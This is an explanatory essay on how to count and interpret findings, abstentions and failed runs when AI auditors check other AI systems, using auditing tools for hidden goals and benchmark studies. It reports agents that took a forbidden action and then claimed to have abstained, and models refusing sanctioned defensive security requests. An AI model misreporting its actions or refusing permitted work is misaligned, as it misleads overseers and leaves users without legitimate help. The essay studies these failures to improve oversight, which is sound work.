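# Interpreting abstention and no-finding rates in automated AI auditing

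## What automated auditors report and what the rates measure

Automated auditing uses AI systems, called auditors, to examine other AI systems or their outputs and report problems. The target of an audit may be a model, a piece of code, a conversation transcript, or a set of evaluation results. Human experts can do the same work, but each audit takes them a lot of time, and the number of models to audit keeps growing. An auditor may report a problem, report no problem, or decline to give a verdict. Either of the last two outcomes can come from a sound audit or a failed one, and counting them does not show which.

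Anthropic built one such auditor, an investigator agent, to look for hidden goals in language models. The agent chats with the target model, searches its training data and inspects its internal workings with interpretability tools. In one run, it hypothesized that the target recommended bottled water too often, and then checked.

In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed to the non-profit Meridian Labs, one model invents a user and a setting and holds a conversation with the target, and a separate model, the judge, scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, with a written justification that cites particular messages. Petri's documentation uses "auditor" only for the model that runs the conversation, but the judge is also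 an auditor in the wider sense, since it examines a transcript and reports what is wrong.

### Four outputs

An audit can end in four ways. The auditor may report a finding, which is a verdict that the target has a stated problem. It may complete the audit and report no problem, which is called "no finding". It may abstain by explicitly declining to judge whether there is a problem. Or the run may be invalid because the auditor crashed, ran out of budget or gave an unreadable answer.

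Many auditors have only some of these outputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an investigator agent examine 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours and required it to end every investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour, so it could not report no finding, however little it found. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an auditing agent reads other agents' transcripts for signs of cheating and must end with "Clean" or "Compromised", so it cannot abstain. Its instructions define "Clean" as "no evidence of misconduct", which describes a no finding, although the word implies the stronger claim that there was no misconduct. *SimVerity* (2026), which audits whether an agent's success in simulation carries over to physical equipment, has three possible outputs: clear, abstain (when the evidence does not qualify) and escalate (when cleared passes turn out to fail).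 Some language-model judges are also designed to abstain, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026).

Users also have to decide what counts as a finding. A Petri score of 4 out of 10 can't be classified as a finding or a no-finding until the user sets a cut-off, and that choice can matter more than the choice of auditor. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how many defective programs a code-auditing system catches when its auditor grades each objection as either blocking or advisory. After eight readings of each program, one of the models tested had raised a blocking objection to about 3.6% of the defective programs. When Dong also counted advisory objections in an exploratory analysis, that share rose to 59.1%, and the share of correct programs the model flagged rose from 3.3% to 34.0%.

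### Three truths

For any given problem, a target is flawed or clean. A test may also include undecidable cases, where the evidence available to the auditor cannot settle the question and the correct response is to abstain. Most undecidable targets are still either flawed or clean, and whoever built the test may know which. *RAILS* (2026), a study in which AI judges approve or decline work based on an agent's own report, includes 30 undecidable pairs. Each pair consists of a clean case and a defective one with the same task, fix and wording. The two cases differ only in a fact that the text does not reveal.

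Other cases are undecidable because the standard has a gap. Of the 110 defective programs in Dong's study, the first three families of auditor missed 57 in every reading. Two model raters later judged that the written specifications for 44 of those 57 did not determine the value the hidden tests expected. That proportion is uncertain because the rating was post hoc and one of the raters was the agent that had run the experiments. Auditors also flagged many other programs whose specifications had the same defect. Still, the ratings suggest that some of the flaws a benchmark records as missed may be undecidable.

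| Auditor's output | Flawed target | Clean target | Undecidable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | **Correct** (detection) | Error (false positive) | Error (verdict without support) |
| No finding | Error (miss) | **Correct** | Error (verdict without support) |
| Abstention | No false verdict, but the flaw goes unreported | No false verdict, but the target goes uncleared | **Correct** |
| Invalid run | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

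A verdict on an undecidable case counts as an error even if it matches the hidden truth, because the auditor could only have guessed. Abstentions on flawed and clean targets are harder to grade. They assert nothing false, and they may be reasonable because the auditor would probably have been wrong (calibrated abstention), or they may avoid a judgement the auditor could have made (evasive abstention). Forensic science has the same difficulty with examiners who answer "inconclusive". A flow diagram that Christina Reed presents for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates whether a result is "appropriate" from whether it is "correct".

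The table has a precedent in medicine. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, trace it to a six-cell matrix that sets positive, negative and inconclusive test results against whether the patient has the disease. Later statisticians kept valid inconclusive results in the matrix and moved uninterpretable ones, such as a blurred scan, to a separate table with missing values. Abstentions differ from invalid runs in much the same way. A nine-cell version adds a column for patients whose reference test, which is supposed to establish whether they have the disease, was inconclusive. That column is similar to "undecidable", except that the investigators do not know the truth either.

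### The basic rates

Suppose an auditor examines 100 code changes, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are clean. It reports the flaw in 12 of the flawed changes, reports no finding in 5 and abstains on 3. It reports a finding in 4 of the clean changes, reports no finding in 66 and abstains on 10.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of audited targets that really have the problem | 20 of 100, or 20% |
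| No-finding rate | Share of cases on which the auditor reports no problem | 71 of 100, or 71% |
| Abstention rate | Share of cases on which the auditor abstains | 13 of 100, or 13% |
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | Share of flawed targets in which the auditor reports the flaw | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean cases on which the auditor reports a finding | 4 of 80, or 5% |
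| Coverage | Share of cases on which the auditor gives a verdict | 87 of 100, or 87% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among the cases on which the auditor gives a verdict | 9 of 87, or about 10% |

Sensitivity here counts an abstention as an unreported flaw. Medical studies sometimes exclude inconclusive results, which would give the same auditor a sensitivity of 12 of 17, or 71%. Medical writers also tend to report specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Stahlmann and colleagues describe a "test yield" that corresponds to coverage.

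A flag counts as a detection only if it identifies the actual flaw, since an auditor can object to something else in a flawed target and be right by luck. In one of Dong's experiments, the auditor flagged 23 of 25 fabricated scientific results, but on later review only 21 of those flags correctly explained the flaw. Counting just those 21 lowers sensitivity from 92% to 84%.

Coverage and selective risk come from the theory of selective prediction, which studies predictors that have the option of not answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) glosses them as how many questions a system answers and how often those answers are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the formal version for a system that attaches a confidence to each case and answers only when the confidence reaches a threshold τ. If N is the number of cases and N(τ) the number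 at or above the threshold, then

coverage = N(τ) / N

selective risk = (wrong answers among those N(τ) cases) / N(τ)

Raising the threshold either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers selective risk too, provided the confidences are informative. When coverage is zero, selective risk is undefined because the formula divides by N(τ), which is then zero.

An auditor is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration differs from accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) compares a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence with one that is right 50% of the time and always states 50% confidence. The second model is calibrated, although it is less accurate.

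### Reading the rates together

Two auditors can have the same no-finding rate but differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose each reports no finding on 60 of its 100 targets. The first audits 60 clean targets and 40 flawed ones. It finds 38 of the 40 flaws and raises two false alarms, so 58 of its 60 no-finding reports are correct. The second audits 10 clean targets and 90 flawed ones. It reports a finding on 40% of each group, so its output is unrelated to whether a target is flawed, and 54 of its 60 no-finding reports are misses. Only the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate distinguish the two auditors, and users don't have any of these outside a test.

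Sensitivity can't be interpreted alone either, because an auditor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Dong let an auditor read each program up to eight times and counted the program as flagged if any reading blocked it. Sensitivity rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight, but with eight readings the auditor also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three families of auditor raised sensitivity to 48.2% and the false-positive rate to 36.0%. The defective programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so these sensitivities are for the harder bugs. Dong concludes that a recall figure "is not portable without its false-positive rate". *AuditBench* can't provide a false-positive rate for clean models, because every target has a hidden behaviour (a base rate of 100%).

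The false-positive rate depends on which clean cases the test includes. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) put an auditor at the end of a chain of AI agents and told it that there might be no defect, in which case reporting none was correct. The auditor never claimed a defect in the 7,996 clean episodes where no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm in a clean episode, the auditor claimed a defect 34.6% of the time for chains of one model and 74.7% for chains of another. For chains of the first model, it claimed a defect in 42.1% of episodes that had a real one. Tested only on clean episodes without alarms, the auditor would have appeared perfectly specific. Across all the episodes, it seems mostly to repeat what the agents have already said, so its no-finding reports are worth little when the agents have missed a defect.

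Abstention rates have the same weakness, because they don't show whether the auditor abstained on the right cases. An auditor that abstains on 30 of 100 cases may have recognised the only 30 that were undecidable, or it may have been able to decide all 100 and abstained on the 30 longest files. Its coverage is 70% either way. Accuracy also doesn't help much without the abstention rate. Ravikumar points out that a model with 85% accuracy and 5% abstention is doing something different from one with 85% accuracy and 40% abstention.

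An abstention rate alone cannot establish whether errors are more common among the cases an auditor would pass over than among the rest. Some of the judges in *RAILS* approved none of the defective work, which by itself would look like excellent detection. But they declined the matching clean work at the same rate, so that, in the study's words, "its zero is refusal, not detection". In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who graded answers abstained more often as the questions became harder. The two AI raters that agreed best with the physicians never abstained, so their wrong grades reached the user with no warning. *SimVerity* publishes its counts of clearances, blocks and abstentions beside every rate because a judge that rarely clears anything, or an audit that omits awkward trials without saying so, can otherwise show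 near-perfect agreement.

### Lack of knowledge and refusal on policy grounds

An auditor may also decline because its developer has trained it to avoid the subject. Ravikumar distinguishes epistemic abstention, where calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, from safety refusal, where a policy rules out the natural answer, and argues that a score for epistemic abstention should exclude safety refusals. Both belong in the abstention row of the table of outputs because the auditor explicitly declines to give a verdict. They still need to be counted separately, because a policy refusal may be unrelated to how hard the case was.

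*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, describes a benchmark whose judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety items for every model under test, regardless of the model's answer. The software averaged the remaining four items without indicating that two were missing. A search of the project's records found the same refusals in all eight earlier results files from that benchmark.

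Refusals of this kind tend to be more common on the tasks that matter for audits. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models, which date from 2024 and may not represent current ones, refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or deflecting answers as refusals. They refused 22.7% of requests for vulnerability assessment, which is a form of auditing, and none of the requests about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

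The remedy depends on why the auditor abstained. An auditor that lacks knowledge may be able to decide once it has more evidence about the target. If it refused, rewording the request may help. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim of authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some apparent refusals are invalid runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) withdrew an earlier refusal rate of 42% for one model because the runs counted as refusals were capacity failures at the provider.

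## Counting verdicts, abstentions and failed runs

Every rate in an audit report rests on earlier decisions about how to label each output, how to check the labels, what to do with invalid runs and which cases to divide by. Suppose an auditor examines 200 test cases, half of them flawed and half clean, with these results:

| | Finding | No finding | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed cases | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
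| Clean cases | 5 | 65 | 30 | 100 |

The auditor's miss rate is 10%, 16.7% or 50%, depending on how one counts the 40 abstentions on flawed cases. Someone must first establish that those 40 outputs were abstentions.

### Labelling each output

Labelling is easiest when the auditor must choose from a fixed list. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents audit hospital records in 750 cases. In each case, the agent answers a question about one patient, such as whether kidney injury followed a CT scan, with one of four verdicts: "Yes", "No", "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" or "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous". "Lack of Data" applies when the record lacks evidence needed to answer the question, such as a blood test from the 48 hours after the scan. "Medically Ambiguous" applies when the evidence is there but does not support a single reading, for instance when the patient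 is on long-term dialysis and the usual thresholds do not apply. A user can respond to a "Lack of Data" verdict by looking for more records and to a "Medically Ambiguous" verdict by asking a specialist.

Even when a system chooses its verdict from a fixed list, the verdict may not match the rest of its report. In one case from Chatrath and colleagues, a patient had liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or exclude an infection, and the reference verdict was "Lack of Data". Of the 16 systems tested, only GPT-5.6 Sol earned credit for raising the missing work-up, but it still answered "No". Chatrath and colleagues score the verdict, so this counts as a wrong answer. Someone labelling the output from its text might have called it an abstention.

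When the output is free text, the label depends on how abstention is defined, and definitions vary widely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions, many of them unanswerable, from 20 datasets. It counts any response that "refrains from directly answering the question" as an abstention, including responses that express uncertainty, add caveats or correct a false premise. For example, a model abstains if it is asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds and replies that leopards have no wings. By this definition, an auditor that reports "probably a memory error, though I could not confirm it" may also have abstained, although most users would read that as a tentative finding.

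*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification at the end of the run as an abstention. An agent that stops silently has not abstained, and neither has one that takes the action while expressing doubts. The paper's 263 pairs of tasks test agents that can act through software tools, for example by cancelling a flight. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other, which differs by a single change that makes going ahead wrong.

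To apply this definition, Liu and colleagues search the log for the forbidden action and have a language-model judge, GPT-5.4, decide whether the final response abstains. Together the two checks sort the runs on tasks that called for abstention into four groups:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Abstained explicitly and took no forbidden action | 59.9% |
| Took no forbidden action but did not say it was abstaining | 17.8% |
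| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Took the action and then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

If silent stops counted as abstentions, the first figure would rise to 77.7%. Liu and colleagues exclude them because the user gets no signal to act on. An audit that stops silently is an invalid run. The log check is less useful for audits, because most of them ask only for a report. About half of the tasks are also of this kind, and the judge alone decides them because there is no forbidden action to look for.

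### Checking the labels against people

A judge that labels abstentions makes mistakes of its own. Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 responses by hand, then used half of them to refine their judge and the other half to test it. They compared three models in the role:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
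| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Precision here is the share of the judge's "abstention" labels that people agreed with, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognised. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest model, which had the highest recall and cost the least to run.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which judge will count abstentions correctly. Suppose these judges labelled the 200-case example, which has 70 abstentions, and performed as they did in the test. Llama 3.1 8B would recognise about 58 of the 70 and mistake about 10 verdicts for abstentions, for a total of 68. GPT-4o would recognise about 54 and mistake about 2 verdicts for abstentions, for a total of 56. GPT-4o, though slightly more accurate, would therefore understate the abstention rate by 7 percentage points. Llama's total would be nearly right only because its errors mostly cancel out. It would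 still mislabel about 22 outputs, and any abstention on a flawed case that it labelled as a no finding would be wrongly counted as a miss.

The AbstentionBench judge's prompt also includes a label stating whether the tested model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could bias the judge's verdict on a borderline response towards the expected answer and make the model look better than it is. Someone using a judge to label an auditor's outputs can avoid this by leaving such labels out of the prompt.

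Liu and colleagues asked three people to rate a sample of 100 task pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Those ratings are evidence about the tasks, not about how often GPT-5.4 labels a response as a person would.

Raw agreement can also make a classifier look better than it is when one label is rare. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. A simple automatic detector labelled whether each agent had checked the calculator's output. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 82.7%. But the reviewer found no checking in 75 of the 81 runs, so a detector that always answered "no check" would have agreed 93% of the time.

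Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement is about 76%, which gives a kappa of 0.29. The reviewer could see the automatic labels, which favours agreement, so the true figure may be lower. Two annotators who labelled another sample without seeing the detector's output also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other. When annotators agree this little, the definition needs work before anyone can attribute the disagreement to the detector. Chance agreement is also high when an auditor rarely abstains, so a check of its abstention labels should report kappa, or precision and recall, beside raw agreement.

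### Keeping invalid runs visible

Invalid runs can change a result more than the auditor's behavior does. In a second experiment, Adeniji and colleagues gave agents chemistry questions that required looking up values. One model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 52% when failed runs counted as wrong and 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly. The runs failed when the model requested several lookups at once and the server could not read the request.

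Neither figure is enough alone. The 52% includes failures caused by a fault in the software around the model. The 97% covers only 53% of the runs, and the missing runs may include a disproportionate share of the questions that need several lookups. Adeniji and colleagues exclude server errors from their accuracy figures but publish the share of runs that remains.

Reported accuracy depends on how runs that hit a step limit are treated. In the arithmetic experiment, the model nemotron-3-ultra was correct in 95.3% of the runs where it gave an answer. In 128 of 1,000 runs it reached the limit or stopped without answering, and including those runs lowers its accuracy to 83.1%. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get from the same set-up, because the higher one describes only the answers the model gave.

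Chatrath and colleagues measure accuracy more strictly, counting a missing or unreadable verdict as incorrect, whatever caused it. This stops a system from raising its score by failing on hard cases. It also means readers can't tell wrong verdicts from crashes unless the number of crashes is reported separately.

The 200-case example has no invalid runs. Suppose the test had included 20 more flawed cases, and the auditor had crashed on all of them. Its sensitivity would be 50% (50 of 100) without those cases and 42% (50 of 120) with them. If it crashed because the files were long, and long files hide more flaws, the 50% would be too optimistic even for cases it could finish. Reporting the 20 crashes separately lets readers calculate either figure.

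### Choosing the denominator

The auditor in the example has 10 misses and 5 false positives. Three treatments of its abstentions give three sets of rates:

| Treatment of abstentions | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded from the total | 10 of 60, or 16.7% | 5 of 70, or 7.1% |
| Kept in the total as non-errors | 10 of 100, or 10% | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Counted as errors | 50 of 100, or 50% | 35 of 100, or 35% |

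One way to compare the treatments is to suppose that the auditor could not abstain. If it would then have cleared m of the 40 flawed cases it abstained on, its miss rate would have been (10 + m)/100, which is between 10% and 50%. Excluding the abstentions gives the same rate as assuming that it would have missed the same share of those 40 cases as it missed of the other 60, which makes m about 6.7. That assumption is doubtful for an auditor that abstains when it is unsure, because it would probably have done worse on those cases.

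How abstentions are counted can change which auditor has the lower miss rate. Suppose a second auditor never abstains and misses 15 of the same 100 flaws. Its miss rate of 15% is slightly lower than the first auditor's if abstentions are excluded, higher if they count as non-errors, and much lower if they count as misses.

By the earlier definitions, the auditor's sensitivity is 50%, its false-positive rate is 5%, its coverage is 130 of 200, or 65%, and its selective risk is 15 of 130, or 11.5%. Abstentions lower sensitivity but don't raise the false-positive rate, which matches what reaches the user, since an abstention leaves a flaw unreported and raises no false alarm. These figures don't measure how serious each outcome is or how likely a cleared target is to be clean, which also depends on the base rate.

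### Inconclusive results in forensic science

Forensic scientists face the same choice over "inconclusive" answers. In the FBI's "Black Box" study, 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) gives the study's false-positive rate as 0.1% and its false-negative rate as 7.5%, both excluding inconclusive responses. Those made up 4,907 of the 17,121 responses, or 29%. A table in the same paper gives the false-positive rate as 0.17%, and without the counts a reader can't tell whether the two figures use the same denominator.

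The effect is larger in a firearms study by the Ames Laboratory. Cuellar (2025), in *The Neglected Error*, reproduces its results for bullets or cartridge cases that came from different guns: 1,421 correct exclusions, 735 inconclusives and 22 false identifications. The published false-positive rate of 1.5% leaves out the inconclusives. The rate is 1.0% if they are included as non-errors and 34.8% if they are counted as errors.

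The objection to leaving out inconclusives is that examiners could then avoid errors by declining hard comparisons. Cuellar notes that an examiner who excluded every pair would have a false-positive rate of zero and be useless. An examiner who called nearly every pair inconclusive could make almost no errors of either kind. Cuellar also reports that inconclusives are far more common in studies than in casework. If examiners reach conclusions in casework on comparisons they would call inconclusive in a study, the study may understate the error rate in casework.

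Luby and colleagues offer some evidence that examiners with similar scores can behave differently. They first scored the FBI data by treating inconclusives as missing at random, which assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the rest. Examiners who were right on 94% to 96% of the comparisons they decided differed substantially in the share of comparisons they decided and in the difficulty of the prints they were given.

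The opposing case is that some evidence supports neither conclusion, so "inconclusive" is the right answer. One reason examiners in the FBI study could give for an inconclusive decision was that the two prints had no overlapping area. Identifying or excluding a source from such a pair would be guessing.

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) defends similar caution in its guidelines, which Cuellar quotes. According to the guidelines, use and abuse can change the marks a gun leaves. If two cartridge cases share the features that come from a gun's design but differ in their finer marks, concluding that different guns fired them "requires a detailed knowledge of the history and treatment of the firearm". Many laboratories forbid such exclusions. An examiner who follows that policy will answer "inconclusive" even when the cartridge cases came from different guns, and counting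 that answer as an error would penalise the examiner for following the rules. Cuellar objects that the guidelines make it harder to exclude a gun than to identify it, and that this is unfair to defendants.

Neither side's argument justifies scoring every inconclusive the same way. An inconclusive on two prints with no overlapping area should be scored differently from one on a clear pair that the examiner preferred not to decide. Recording whether the prints truly match isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the test also needs a label for whether the evidence was good enough to decide.

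A denominator can go wrong in other ways too. Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, examine a Miami-Dade police study in which examiners made 42 false identifications. Four calculations use the same 42 errors:

| Decisions in the denominator | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1,398 (true source absent, plus 39 errors made when it was present) | 3.0% |
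| 995 (the same, without inconclusives) | 4.2% |
| 4,536 (all decisions) | 0.9% |
| 3,687 (all decisions, without inconclusives) | 1.1% |

The two higher rates, which come from the police study, combine different populations. Of the 42 errors, 39 occurred when the true source was among the candidates, but the denominator leaves out nearly all the other decisions made in that situation. In 35 of those 39, the examiner chose the right person but the wrong finger. When the true source was absent, examiners made 3 false identifications in 1,359 decisions, or 0.2%. All of the calculations exclude the 1,411 prints, about a quarter of those returned, that examiners had already set aside as unsuitable for comparison.

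An auditor that reports the wrong problem in a flawed target has raised a false alarm, much like an examiner who names the wrong finger. These false alarms need a separate count, because adding them to the numerator of a false-positive rate whose denominator contains only clean cases would repeat the Miami-Dade mistake.

### Over-commitment and over-abstention

CliniCARE-Bench has the label that the forensic studies lack. Each case has a reference verdict, which may be one of the two "Indeterminate" verdicts, so Chatrath and colleagues can measure separately how often a system decides when it should abstain and how often it abstains when it should decide:

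over-commitment rate = (cases that call for abstention but receive "Yes" or "No") / (all cases that call for abstention)

over-abstention rate = (cases with a definite answer on which the system abstains) / (all cases with a definite answer)

Across the 16 systems, over-commitment rates ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention rates from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system's over-commitment rate was higher than its over-abstention rate, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems abstain too little.

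The published percentages are consistent with a split of 150 cases that call for abstention and 600 with a definite answer. On that split, Claude Opus 5 wrongly decided 48 of the 150 (32.0%) and wrongly abstained on 63 of the 600 (10.5%). Its error rate was higher on cases that called for abstention, but across all 750 cases it produced more needless abstentions than unsupported verdicts. A different mix of cases would change that balance.

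Invalid runs can also make the over-commitment and over-abstention rates look better, because the current formulas count an unreadable verdict in the denominator but never in either numerator. A system that crashed on every case would have zero for both rates and zero accuracy. Reports should therefore give the number of invalid runs alongside the two rates.

The reference verdicts are uncertain. Three AI systems produced most of them by majority vote, and two of the three, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also being ranked. In a sample of 70 cases where at least two of the three agreed, a clinician reached the same verdict in 64. The clinician matched all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split ones. In a separate sample, two clinicians agreed on 80% of verdicts. Some of the recorded over-commitments and over-abstentions may therefore be cases on which experts would disagree.

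In the 200-case example, every case is labelled either flawed or clean. By these formulas, the auditor's over-abstention rate is 70 of 200, or 35%. Its over-commitment rate is undefined because no cases are labelled undecidable.

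## Building tests in which no finding is the correct answer

If every target in a test is flawed, reporting a finding can't lower an auditor's score. Even when the finding must name the actual flaw, the auditor can add extra guesses without penalty. The auditor in the 200-case example finds 50 of its 100 flawed cases, so an auditor that flagged everything would score twice as high on those cases. The difference shows on the clean cases, where the first auditor raises 5 false alarms and the second raises 100. AuditBench's main evaluation has no clean targets, so it can't support this comparison.

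Leaving out clean cases can change which of two auditors looks better. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, had two models audit logs from trading and tool-using agents. The test had 100 logs with no defect, 100 with one and 100 with two. On the logs with two defects, deepseek-v4-pro named both in 78 and glm-5 in 23. But deepseek-v4-pro reported defects in 98 of the 100 clean logs, compared with 45 for glm-5. Over all 300 logs, glm-5 returned exactly the right set of defects 108 times and deepseek-v4-pro 29 times.

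### Pairs that differ in one detail

Adding clean cases helps only if the auditor can't recognise them by some irrelevant feature. If the flawed files are longer or older than the clean ones, an auditor can score well by flagging long or old files. Matched pairs reduce this risk because the clean and flawed versions share everything except the flaw. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one written to the same requirement.

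One clean version may not rule out every shortcut. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether AI judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They built three kinds of case that bear on this:

| Case | What the answer cites | Correct output | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A standard, after its replacement | Finding | None |
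| Date control | The same standard, before its replacement | No finding | Flagging every old document |
| Decoy | An older standard that a newer one amended but did not replace | No finding | Flagging any document with a newer neighbour |

In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, regardless of the date. Its detection rate on the faults would have looked excellent without the date controls.

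Matching decoys to real cases can also miss a feature. After the runs, Shah and colleagues noticed that replaced standards shared most of their abstracts with their successors, while the decoys shared little with the documents that amended them. Their analysis suggests the judges treated resemblance as a sign of replacement, so the decoys could not fully test whether the judges distinguish replacements from amendments. Comparing the two groups on length, wording and overlap before the audits begin can catch such problems.

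Changing one detail may create more than one flaw. In Xue's trading logs, an agent states how much of an asset it intends to hold, and a risk check approves an amount. One rule caps the approved amount, and another requires a record of any change from the intended amount. In an earlier version of the test, changing the intended amount in a log that already broke the cap also broke the second rule. The answer key listed only the first violation, so auditors lost marks for correctly reporting the second. For the new test, Xue wrote two separate programs to check the rules and kept a log only if the violations exactly matched the key. A clean log in this test follows those rules, but it could still have some other problem.

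Matched pairs also allow a stricter score that gives credit only when the auditor is right about both members. An auditor that always reports a finding scores zero, as does one that never reports a finding, and one that tosses a coin for each member scores 25% on average.

### A prompt that permits no finding

An auditor can't be expected to report no finding if its instructions say that a flaw exists. Xue's earlier prompts said that exactly one record or step had a defect, while the new prompt says that the log "may contain zero, one, or multiple defects".

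*Audit Without Verification* shows how much this wording can matter. In an early run, the prompt told the auditor that a defect had been introduced. The auditor agreed in 62.3% of clean episodes for one chain of agents and 83.3% for the other, although no agent had raised an alarm. Under a neutral prompt, it claimed no defects in such episodes. The original prompt also seems to have hurt its performance on defective episodes. For one chain, the auditor located the origin of the defect in 26.0% of episodes under that prompt and 38.2% under the neutral one.

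Permission alone may not be enough, since deepseek-v4-pro flagged 98 of 100 clean logs under Xue's permissive prompt. Other parts of the instructions can also push an auditor towards findings. Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o whether programs met their requirements. On one set of problems, it rejected 26.2% of correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked to explain its answer, and 73.2% when asked to explain and propose a fix. Its acceptance of buggy programs fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer prompts made it stricter with both correct and buggy code. Mistral Small, however, rejected slightly fewer correct programs in that set when asked for an explanation, but more when also asked for a fix.

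### The backtest study

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) combined matched pairs with a comparison of prompts. A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data to estimate how well it would have worked. It can mislead if, for example, the strategy uses prices a trader could not yet have known, an error called look-ahead.

Ulesov and colleagues wrote 48 pairs of backtests, six for each of eight kinds of flaw, and presented them as both code and prose. In one pair, the clean version delays each trading signal by one step, while the flawed version calculates it from a future return. The clean versions include safeguards that a careful researcher would add, such as realistic trading costs.

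There were three prompts. The "open" prompt did not list the kinds of flaw, the "closed" prompt listed all eight, and the "clean-aware" prompt added that clean cases were common. The main auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received all three prompts for both code and prose. Three other models audited only the code. The study covers 1,440 audits, all of which gave readable answers after some reruns. The main auditor's results were:

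| Prompt | Format | Flawed items found | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Prose | 39 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Open | Code | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Closed | Prose | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Closed | Code | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Clean-aware | Prose | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Clean-aware | Code | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the open prompt, the auditor flagged more clean code items than flawed ones. It judged both items correctly in at most 3 of the 48 pairs. Across the study, most false positives were legitimate safeguards reported as flaws. For example, one report of unrealistic trading costs cited the line that set realistic costs.

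On code, listing the kinds of flaw removed 35 of the 45 false positives and all 13 misses. Many of the errors under the open prompt therefore arose because it didn't define what counted as a flaw. Adding a sentence saying that clean cases were common removed the remaining 10 false positives without causing any misses. This second drop is unlikely to be chance, because if the added sentence had no effect, all 10 changed verdicts would go in the same direction only about 1 time in 500.

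The four models differed far more on clean items than on flawed ones. With the clean-aware prompt on code, the results were:

| Model | Flawed items found | Clean items flagged | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 (0%) | 0% to 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 8.7% to 29.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 of 48 | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 65.7% to 88.3% |
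| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42 of 48 (87.5%) | 0 of 48 (0%) | 0% to 7.4% |

A ranking by recall would tie the first three models and put Gemini last, although Gemini flagged no clean items and GPT-4o mini flagged most of them. Stated confidence would not have reliably identified the bad findings, since 35.0% of the judgements on clean items were false positives even among the 281 audits with the highest confidence.

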